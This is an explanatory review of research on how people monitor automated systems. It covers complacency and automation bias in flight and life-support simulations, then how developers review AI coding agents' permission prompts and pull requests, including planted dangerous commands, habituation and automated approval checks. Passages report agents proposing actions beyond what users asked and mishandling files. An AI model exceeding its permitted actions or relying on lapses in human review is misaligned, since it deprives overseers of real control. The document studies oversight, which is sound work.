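T is the trust score, and the curve falls as trust rises. The researchers estimated k and w from the data and compared the models on the 12% they had not used for fitting. The four-level model had a log-likelihood of −43.4 and the curve −44.6, where closer to zero means better predictions. Predicting each of the roughly 67 choices by coin toss would have scored about −46.4, so knowing a student's trust helped only slightly in predicting what she would do next.

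The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of trust. A student's trust level determined which task the robot received in the next round, so students at different levels were deciding whether to watch different tasks. Students may have watched less at the highest trust level partly because that task looked easier or duller to watch.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Watching a system can also change how much people trust it. In Muir and Moray's experiments, even a harmless sign of incompetence reduced trust, and an operator who watches closely will see more such signs. Suppose two supervisors start with the same trust in an agent that fails on one run in ten. One watches every run, while the other does something else and hears about only half the failures. After 40 runs, the first will know of about four failures and the second about two. The first will probably trust the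 agent less, and her closer monitoring will have caused the difference.

People may also adjust their trust ratings to fit what they have done. Patton writes that Sheridan suggested early on that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to be able to trust it. Zahedi's students rated the robot after each round, so a student who had just left it unwatched might have rated it higher to justify her choice. If she then chose labelling over watching again in the next round, for the same reason as before, her trust would seem to predict her choice without having caused it.

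A heavier workload can make people monitor a system less even when their trust in it stays the same or falls. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which a heavier workload made people spend less time looking at the automated task but had no effect on their trust. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people trusted the automation less and looked at it less as their workload increased.

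*Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* reports that a high-trust group of drivers spent more time on videos, looked less often at the areas relevant to driving, and found the drive less demanding than a low-trust group did. The researchers conclude that trust reduced mental workload. A more direct explanation is that monitoring is part of the workload, and watching a video is easier than watching the road.

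### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether trust itself reduces monitoring, researchers would have to change trust without changing how likely a failure seems, how serious it would be or how busy the supervisor is. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that a system's behaviour can affect people's dependence on it through trust only if people face a salient choice and depending on the system carries some risk. Zahedi's task meets both conditions, so researchers could adapt it to test this.

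Before each choice, students would rate their trust in the robot and separately estimate its chance of failing. The researchers would randomly vary something that might affect trust but carries no information about reliability, such as how polite the robot's messages are. If students with the polite robot trusted it more and watched it less, but estimated the same chance of failure as the other students, trust would be affecting monitoring separately from those estimates. Some students would skip the trust questions, in case answering them changes what people do.

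The researchers would also vary the pay for labelling. Reducing it from 100 points to 25 would lower the break-even failure rate from 29% to about 9%. To earn the most, a student who expects the robot to fail 20% of the time should then switch from labelling to watching, even if her trust in the robot stays the same.

To test whether monitoring affects trust, the researchers would assign some students to watch for several rounds and others to label images, and compare their trust ratings. Everyone would supervise the same tasks in the same order. The experiment would also need to be larger than the existing ones. Even an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of −0.21 between people requires about 175 participants, nearly three times as many as Zahedi and colleagues had.

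## Complacency: when watching less is a mistake

A supervisor who watches a system less as its record improves may be making better use of her time. Calling her complacent implies she has cut back too far. In everyday speech the word also suggests wilful neglect, and accident investigators often use it loosely. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, mentions a scheme for classifying human error that lists complacency as a harmful mental state without defining it.

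Most research definitions of complacency share three elements, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. The standard can be how often she should ideally check the system, or a rule such as an airline's procedure for scanning instruments.

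Complacency is easy to confuse with automation bias and with a vigilance decrement. Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information or judgement. People with this bias may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). A vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as the watch goes on.

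Suppose the customer-records agent is about to overwrite the wrong account, and company rules require the supervisor to read every change before it takes effect. If she is answering email instead, she is complacent. If she reads the change, sees that the account number doesn't match the form, and approves it anyway because the agent is usually right, she shows automation bias. If she has been reading changes carefully for two hours and no longer notices a mismatch, the likely cause is a vigilance decrement. Complacency and automation bias overlap when she approves the change unread because the agent recommended it.

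### Missed failures in a flight simulation

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did two tasks by hand, keeping a moving target centred and managing the aircraft's fuel. An automated routine did a third task, watching for system malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed.

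For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it alternated between the high and the low share every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with the alternating one.

The same laboratory described its results in a US Navy report, Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993). Participants caught only about 32% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with over 75% when they monitored by hand. Eight experienced pilots did better, but their detection rate also fell, from about 70% by hand to about 55% with automation.

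In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the monitoring task. The participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. The malfunctions were therefore not too subtle to see. A vigilance decrement alone is also a poor explanation, since it should affect people with one task at least as much as people with three.

More likely, people moved their attention to the manual tasks, which would go wrong if neglected. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that this may be a rational strategy, particularly when the automation is reliable. Whether it was a mistake in the flight simulation depends on how much a missed malfunction matters compared with poor tracking or badly managed fuel, which a detection rate doesn't measure.

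Alternating reliability may also help because it gives supervisors a good reason to keep checking. If a routine can get worse at any time, ten minutes of good performance is weak evidence about the next ten.

### When failures are rarer

Real autopilots fail far less often than the automated routine in these experiments. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single failure of an automated system. Participants were more likely to miss the failure when they had other tasks and when it came late in the session.

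In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also used a single failure, over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. They were much worse at detecting the failure when the system had been realistically reliable, and their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with it. Detection was also worse on displays that took more mental effort to monitor. Participants trusted the more reliable systems more and monitored them less well, though the rarity of failures could explain both.

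Reliability seems to affect monitoring less when one person watches several systems at once. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They looked at all three about equally and detected failures at similar rates on each. To catch as many failures as possible, they should probably have shifted some attention from the 95% display to the 70% display, which failed six times as often.

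The same participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm alerts the supervisor, whereas a miss has to be found without help. Comparing detection rates across experiments therefore requires care, because a low rate may reflect the kind of failure as much as the person's effort.

### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not show that a supervisor was complacent. A supervisor with several tasks has to leave each of them unwatched for a while, and some failures will come and go in those gaps even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To show that she looked too rarely, an observer needs to know how often she looked and how often she should have.

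Suppose a malfunction is visible for 10 seconds and a supervisor's other duties leave her time for one look every 15 seconds. Even if she never misreads a gauge, she will catch only two malfunctions in three. Telling her to be less complacent won't help, but giving some of her duties to a colleague might. Moray and Inagaki thought the word "complacency" unfairly blamed operators for behaviour that, in a passage Aerossurance quotes, "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

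The argument also shows that complacency is a circular explanation. *The danger of losing situation awareness* illustrates this with an exchange by the psychologist John Flach, in which someone lost track of the situation because she was complacent, and the evidence that she was complacent is that she lost track of it. The article concludes that Moray and Inagaki showed complacency to be "nonsense".

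A single missed malfunction is some evidence of careless monitoring, but it doesn't prove that a supervisor was complacent. Complacency might still be demonstrated by comparing a supervisor's misses with a proper standard. Suppose diligent supervisors miss a third of malfunctions, careless ones miss two-thirds, and half of all supervisors are careless. After one miss, the probability that a supervisor is careless rises from 50% to 67%. If she misses eight out of ten, it rises to 98%. But an investigator can do this calculation only if he knows how many malfunctions a diligent person would miss in the same job, and after an accident he usually has only one miss to consider.

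According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, several eye-tracking studies found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated task than people who caught them. Looking less probably contributed to the misses. But the findings don't show that those people looked less than they should have, because even among good monitors, some will look less than others.

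Merritt and colleagues' questionnaire, which gives their paper its title, has the same limitation. They asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation and how often they would monitor it in imaginary situations. People with more relaxed attitudes said they would monitor less (a correlation of −0.42). The researchers counted less monitoring as more complacency without working out how much each situation called for, so some people with high complacency scores may have been choosing well.

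### A standard for how often to look

According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the optimal rate of looking is very difficult to define rigorously for supervisory monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to define it for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. The more a person's penalty exceeds the lowest possible one, the less efficient her monitoring was.

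The model's optimal strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This can be consistent with the break-even rule if failures are visible only briefly. Suppose each failure lasts 10 seconds. A look then catches any failure that began in the previous 10 seconds, so every look is worth the same as long as looks are at least 10 seconds apart. If one look is worthwhile, so is another, until the supervisor is looking every 10 seconds and more frequent looks would catch no additional failures. Greater reliability makes each look less valuable, but it doesn't change the best rate until looking stops being worthwhile.

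For faults that last until somebody finds them, such as a robot stuck in a doorway, the best interval between checks does get longer as the system becomes more reliable. A monitoring standard that suits one kind of failure may therefore be wrong for another.

When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, and poorly compared with the optimum. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency. If people had become complacent because the automation kept working well, their monitoring should have got worse.

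This is good evidence against the idea that people miss failures because each success makes them a little more careless. It is weaker evidence against complacency as Parasuraman and Manzey define it, which requires only that people look too little and perform worse. Someone could be complacent in this sense from the first minute and improve later. The measured loss also reflects how people divide their attention overall, so a high figure could come from looking at the wrong moments as well as from looking too seldom.

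### A disaster on the best possible schedule

Suppose a supervisor checks a delivery robot once an hour, which her company has correctly worked out to be the best interval. One minute after a check, the robot gets stuck in front of a fire door. Half an hour later a fire breaks out, and someone is injured because the door won't open. Despite the injury, the supervisor was not complacent, because she checked the robot as often as she should have.

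A good estimate of the harm from a stuck robot includes the small chance of a fire, so a risk to someone's life doesn't by itself show that hourly checks were too few. If the company left that chance out of its estimate, the standard was wrong, and whoever set it made the mistake. The supervisor would share the blame if she knew that the robot's route passed a fire door and told nobody.

Suppose a colleague skips every check for a 40-hour week. If the robot gets stuck about once in 100 hours, there is a two in three chance that it won't get stuck that week. On a literal reading of the definition, he is complacent only if it does, because otherwise performance doesn't suffer. A better test, which doesn't depend on luck, is whether skipping the checks reduced his chance of catching a failure. It did, whether or not a failure occurred.

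Whether a supervisor counts as complacent can also depend on whose interests the standard reflects. A supervisor who watches little because she bears little of the loss from a failure may be complacent by her employer's standard but not by her own, and calling her complacent obscures why she watches so little.

Aerossurance reports that the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones recommended replacing the label "complacency" with two questions, whether the person perceived the risk and whether she was willing to tolerate it. A supervisor who thinks her robot never gets stuck needs better information. If she knows it gets stuck but doesn't care, more information won't change what she does, and her employer may have to change her incentives.

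### Checking a diagnosis

A standard is easier to define when a supervisor has to verify a recommendation, because the task determines what she needs to check. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used this approach in experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. The relevant tank levels, flow rates and graphs are hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the computer can record which ones she opens before she accepts the diagnosis.

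Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, trained 88 engineering students to diagnose seven faults without help, then gave them a diagnostic aid. They warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to cross-check every diagnosis. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond quickly to an icon that appeared about twice a minute. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Half the students had already seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start.

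| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Accepted the wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure | Accepted the wrong diagnosis, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of students who had never seen the system fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. A longer run of successes did not make students significantly more likely to accept it. Among those who had never seen a failure, fewer accepted it after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

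In the longer sessions, students who had not seen a failure opened 92% of the information they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, and those who had seen one opened 97%. Most students were therefore doing nearly everything the researchers had asked. The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Trust gradually returned to about its initial level after some 20 correct diagnoses, while checking stayed close to complete.

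Students who had seen a failure may have been reasoning well rather than recovering from a bias. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees 20 correct diagnoses should expect a failure rate of 1 in 22. One earlier error nearly doubles the expected rate to 2 in 23, which makes each check more valuable.

### Looking without noticing

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the information they needed, but five had. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned these five immediately afterwards, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although the display had shown it was much too low. The fifth student remembered the contradictory information correctly but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid.

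Forgetting probably doesn't explain all four cases, since only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble remembering. The students may have looked at the nitrogen reading without taking it in, as the researchers believe. They may also have read it correctly, then remembered it as normal because they had just accepted a diagnosis that required it to be normal. Questions asked after the decision can't distinguish these possibilities, and four people are too few to show how common either is. In the group's earlier experiments, however, up to half of the people who followed wrong advice had also opened everything they needed.

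These students would pass any test based on how often they looked. In terms of the break-even rule, they put in the full effort of monitoring but had a low detection probability. Calling this complacency is misleading, because telling them to check more would not have helped. Asking them to write down what a reading implies before they see the aid's diagnosis might help, though Bainbridge observed that operators can write down numbers without thinking about them.

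Moving a display to a more prominent place may not be enough either. In two experiments described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people still missed an automated task's failures when it was in the centre of the screen. Highlighting important information can make matters worse if the highlighting also fails. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people had one automated aid that highlighted aircraft on a possible collision course and another that did more of the work for them. When both aids failed, people were worse at noticing, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to know where to look.

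### Training with failures

The effect of the early failure suggests that supervisors should experience some failures during training. In an earlier Berlin experiment, people who had experienced failures in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail.

Experiencing one kind of failure may not make supervisors more careful about another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of their 24 participants experienced missed alarms in training, while the others were only warned that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms later monitored better for faults that raised no alarm and overlooked fewer of them. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully than the others and were just as likely to accept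 wrong ones. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

This specificity is sensible up to a point, because an alarm that misses faults is not strong evidence that the diagnoses are wrong. Someone training to supervise the customer-records agent should therefore see it merge the wrong accounts as well as mistype an address. The specificity also makes training least useful against failures that nobody has thought of.

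Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Practice with a system that works perfectly may even teach people that checking is pointless. Experiencing failures seems more promising than practice or warnings, but in the Berlin experiment it reduced errors without eliminating them.

### Returning the task to the person

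Another approach is to let the supervisor do the automated task herself from time to time. In Morrison's report, Parasuraman, Mouloua and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18 people used the same flight simulation for 90 minutes. They caught about 35% of the failures in the automated monitoring task during the first 40 minutes. Some then did that task by hand for ten minutes, while a control group kept using the automation.

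After the automation resumed, people who had done the task by hand for ten minutes caught about 60% of its failures, roughly twice as many as the control group. Ten minutes of extra work should leave most of a vigilance decrement in place, so the improvement is further evidence that the earlier misses were not simply due to tiredness. Experienced pilots also improved.

The benefit faded over the following blocks. In a further experiment, participants took the task back for two ten-minute periods in a two-hour session, and their detection remained better than before the first manual period. They spent a sixth of the session doing work the automation could have done. That may be reasonable for a pilot, who also needs to keep her manual skills, but it would be a lot of work for someone who uses a software agent to avoid it.

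Returning the task only to people who need it can save some of this time. One group in the 90-minute experiment took over only if their detection rate had been below a set level, and they benefited about as much as those who took over on a fixed schedule. But a company can measure a supervisor's detection rate only if it knows about the failures she missed, or inserts artificial ones.

Switching control too often can also hurt performance. In another of the laboratory's experiments, the automation took over a tracking task for two minutes at a time, and people did worse the more often control switched between them and the automation. The effect appeared to be smaller when people chose when to switch. These results were preliminary, and people who were already struggling may have switched more often.

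A short manual period helps, but the reason is less clear. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that researchers knew a good deal about when the method worked but lacked a strong psychological theory of it, and proposes a computer model based on a simulated learning network. The simplest explanation is that doing a task reminds people what its failures look like. It may also make them expect to be responsible for the task again soon.

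Monitoring more is not always better. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues had people do three tasks for 90 minutes, one of them automated, and tested four levels of automation reliability. Without planned periods of manual control, people looked less and less at automation that never failed, and more and more at automation that always failed. Manual periods greatly reduced both changes. But both changes were sensible responses to what people saw, at least if the system was going to stay the same, so manual periods are most useful when the system might change.

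## Justified trust or habit: how developers review AI coding agents

A supervisor who checks a system less after months of good results may have learned that it is reliable, or may have stopped paying attention to what she checks. Developers who use AI coding agents are a good group for studying the difference because their tools record many of their decisions. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to complete tasks by editing files and running commands. Developers supervise it mainly at two points. While it works, it may show a permission prompt, a request to run a particular command. When it finishes, it may submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back.

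### What calibration and habituation predict

A developer with well-calibrated trust reduces her checks only as far as the agent's record justifies. Habituation, by contrast, is a response that weakens with repetition, so a habituated developer pays less attention to the fiftieth approval prompt than to the first, even if the fiftieth is a request to delete a database.

Justified trust and habit would both lead developers to approve an agent's work more often and put less effort into reviewing it, since under the break-even rule a developer has less reason to check an agent that seldom fails. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what developers stop checking and what makes them start again.

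| What researchers could observe | If developers are learning | If developers are habituating |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Rise if the agent's record is good | Rise with the number of requests, even if the record is poor |
| Effort | Falls most for routine, low-risk requests | Falls for all requests |
| Rejection of bad work | Stays high where mistakes are costly or easy to see | Falls, even for obvious mistakes |
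| Response to a failure or a new version | Closer checking | Little change |

A developer who sensibly stops reading routine requests because the agent has a good record will still miss the rare dangerous one, as will a developer who approves requests out of habit. A good test to distinguish justified trust from habit would plant known mistakes at random points and vary the agent's record separately from the number of requests it makes.

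Researchers could also change a prompt's appearance without changing its content. A new layout gives no information about the risk, so if a developer then catches more dangerous commands, habit was probably part of the reason she missed them before. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues in which varying the appearance of security warnings reduced habituation. By contrast, news that the agent has a new, untested version is information about risk, and a developer who learns from evidence should respond by checking more.

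### Four hundred reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each person's early reviews with their late ones, using 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
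| Reviews that approved the changes | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Even among these reviewers' last reviews, more than half ended without approval. The shift is also smaller if we compare the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

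The median time between opening a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 in the second. This includes the time a request spends waiting, so the increase probably reflects a longer queue rather than slower reading.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests. In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. The median size of agents' changes stayed about the same, so smaller submissions probably don't explain the rise. Among people who reviewed several agents, approvals rose by a similar amount for Copilot, Devin and Codex (between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points), which suggests that the rise wasn't due to one company improving its agent. Approvals fell for a fourth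 agent, Cursor, though that estimate rests on only ten pairs of reviewer and agent.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. If agents were improving over time, approvals should rise with the date, whereas if reviewers were becoming habituated, approvals should rise with the number of reviews they had done. In models fitted to each reviewer separately, more experience was associated with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while a later date was associated with more approvals for only 46%. This evidence is weaker than it appears because a person's experience and the date always increase together, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

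None of these checks shows whether the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues say that they had no direct measure of its quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents got better. All four main agents received updates during the period. Approvals of human-written code fell, so general leniency can't explain the rise, but better agents could.

Approval rates can rise because the code improves or because reviewers approve more faulty code. Suppose reviewers approve 45% of sound pull requests and 5% of faulty ones. If the share of sound requests rose from 57% to 93%, the overall approval rate would rise from 28% to 42% without any change in the reviewers. It would rise just as much if the code stayed the same and reviewers began approving 39% of faulty requests, nearly eight times as many as before.

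Yu and colleagues favour habituation because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that a calibrated reviewer would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. But the break-even rule implies that a calibrated reviewer would also inspect less closely, since closer inspection is worth less when faults are rarer. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers often comment to point out problems and will have less to say about a better pull request even if they read every line. The results are compatible with habituation, but they would look much the same if reviewers had learned that the agents were improving.

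In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests. Of these, 64.9% said they initially trusted them less than human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. Yet by June 2025, the GitHub reviewers were approving agents' requests about ten percentage points more often than human-written ones. People may overstate their strictness, but the findings don't necessarily conflict, because the survey asked different people and developers may give agents simpler tasks.

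Reviewers can also approve bad code because it is hard to understand. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. Labeling it as written by a human or an AI made no clear difference. But people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which can be explained without trust or habit.

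### A dangerous command among the prompts

Experimenters can avoid the problem of unknown quality by planting a mistake, because they then know which request is bad. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but approving it did no harm.

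Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anyone who read the prompt could see the danger, but testers responded to it less as prompts accumulated, as would be expected from habituation. Turan's model of reviewer fatigue includes a similar decline, but it starts with a reviewer who judges every request correctly. In the experiment, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A habit formed during the session can explain the fall in refusals, but most of the failures must have another cause. Some testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work.

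Others may have seen no reason to read the prompts. The code was not their own, so under the break-even rule their loss from a failure was close to zero. Developers working on their own projects might do better. Anthropic also does not report randomizing the position of the planted command, so the testers who met it after 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether catching one would have made them more careful. And the company was testing its own product, in support of a decision to replace manual approval with an automated check. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

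People did much better in an independent experiment with fewer and plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action individually stopped about 60% of the excessive ones. A supervisor soon learns that reading requests is worthwhile when more than a third of them are bad, while a developer who sees hundreds of harmless commands for every dangerous one learns that it isn't.

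Yan also asked some participants to set rules in advance for whole categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow each category, forbid it or have the agent ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions case by case, and they approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. This group let through about 60% of excessive actions.

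### Prompts and plans

Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A developer who read every prompt would also approve 97% of them if that many were safe, so the approval rate alone is not a sign of carelessness. The rejected plans show that users have not fallen into the habit of approving everything the agent presents.

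But approving a plan is different from approving a command. A developer may reject a harmless plan because she prefers another design, but she has little reason to reject a harmless command. A plan also covers many commands and is written in ordinary language, so it makes sense to spend more effort reviewing it. However, a sound plan can still lead to a harmful command, and few people seem to look for one when they review commands.

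By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Developers who turn off the permission prompts have made a decision and know that nobody is checking the commands, whereas those who approve prompts out of habit may believe they are still checking.

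Approval prompts can also fail to help users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a program's setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains. The reports show that users missed some dangers that more careful reading would not have revealed. They can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they leave out the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

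### Approving automatically and interrupting more

As users gain experience with a coding agent, they may monitor it less by approving its actions and more by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. More experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns.

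Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users interrupt more often, which would be unlikely if they had stopped paying attention.

Refusing a prompt is also an intervention, so the increase in interruptions does not show that experienced users step in more overall. Suppose a turn contains four approval prompts and users reject each one 3% of the time. A developer who approves by hand would then refuse something in about 11% of turns, compared with the 9% that experienced users interrupt. The comparison is also between users at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions within a few months are not typical newcomers. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more correction. Some of the rise in automatic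 approval may also come from people learning how to change the default setting of manual approval.

Anthropic used its own model to classify a large sample of interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons. Of 203 respondents, 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

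Watching and interrupting therefore seems better for keeping the agent on the right task. A developer who follows the work is more likely to notice when reasonable steps add up to a bad result, and she spends less time approving harmless requests. But this approach is worse at preventing sudden damage, because she may see a command only after it has run. She can restore a file the agent edited by mistake, but she can't take back an email it sent to a customer.

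Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, 100 independent actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. The two methods work best together, with the agent asking before irreversible actions and otherwise working without prompts, though the developer still has to be watching when something goes wrong.

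### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers said they rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They put more effort into planning the task beforehand and reviewing the result. Even in review, they often took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

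Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that these developers saw little need to watch because they gave agents small, quick tasks. That would be a sensible reason, but it may no longer apply to many developers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now often work for hours. A developer who still checks only at the end of such a task may find that an early mistake has spoiled the work that followed.

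In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both, and many probably watch some tasks and ignore others.

The answers show signs of both learning and habituation. About a third (31.8%) said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, and 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission prompts over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Developers can reasonably relax about a kind of request that has always been harmless, but someone who has stopped caring may not notice a different kind of request.

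Most respondents (76.6%) reported checking requests more carefully if they involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so if a request was unexpected. A calibrated developer should do this, but it is hard to reconcile with the testers who approved a clearly dangerous command. The answers may describe what people intend to do rather than what they do. A developer who hasn't read a command can't recognise that it is risky, so she won't know to check it more carefully.

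Time pressure also reduces scrutiny. Another interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. The deadline alone could explain this, without any change in his trust in the agent or his habits. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against designing tools that treat repeated approval as a preference. If a developer in a hurry repeatedly approves a certain command, such a tool may stop requesting approval for it, even when she has time to review it.

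Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

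Knowing about problems with agents did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This looks like evidence against calibration, because a calibrated developer should check more after learning of problems. But developers who delegate a lot may hear about more problems, and problems with someone else's agent may have little bearing on their own.

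Some researchers expect monitoring to get worse because using agents erodes the skills that monitoring requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and propose training, rotation of reviewers and deliberate pauses in the agent's work. If they are right, a developer could pay attention, know the agent's record well and still approve bad code because she can no longer recognise it. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agents' code harder to understand because they hadn't written it. But reading unfamiliar code has always been hard, and Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence from other uses of automation. Showing that developers' ability to review has declined would require following the same people for years.

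### Checking the checker

Companies have begun to let another program decide whether to approve an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, an automated check allows or blocks each action. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option for actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. In one example from OpenAI's own use, agents took 10,000 actions, 720 of which needed approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 and denied 7, and only 3 of the denials led the agent to stop and ask a person.

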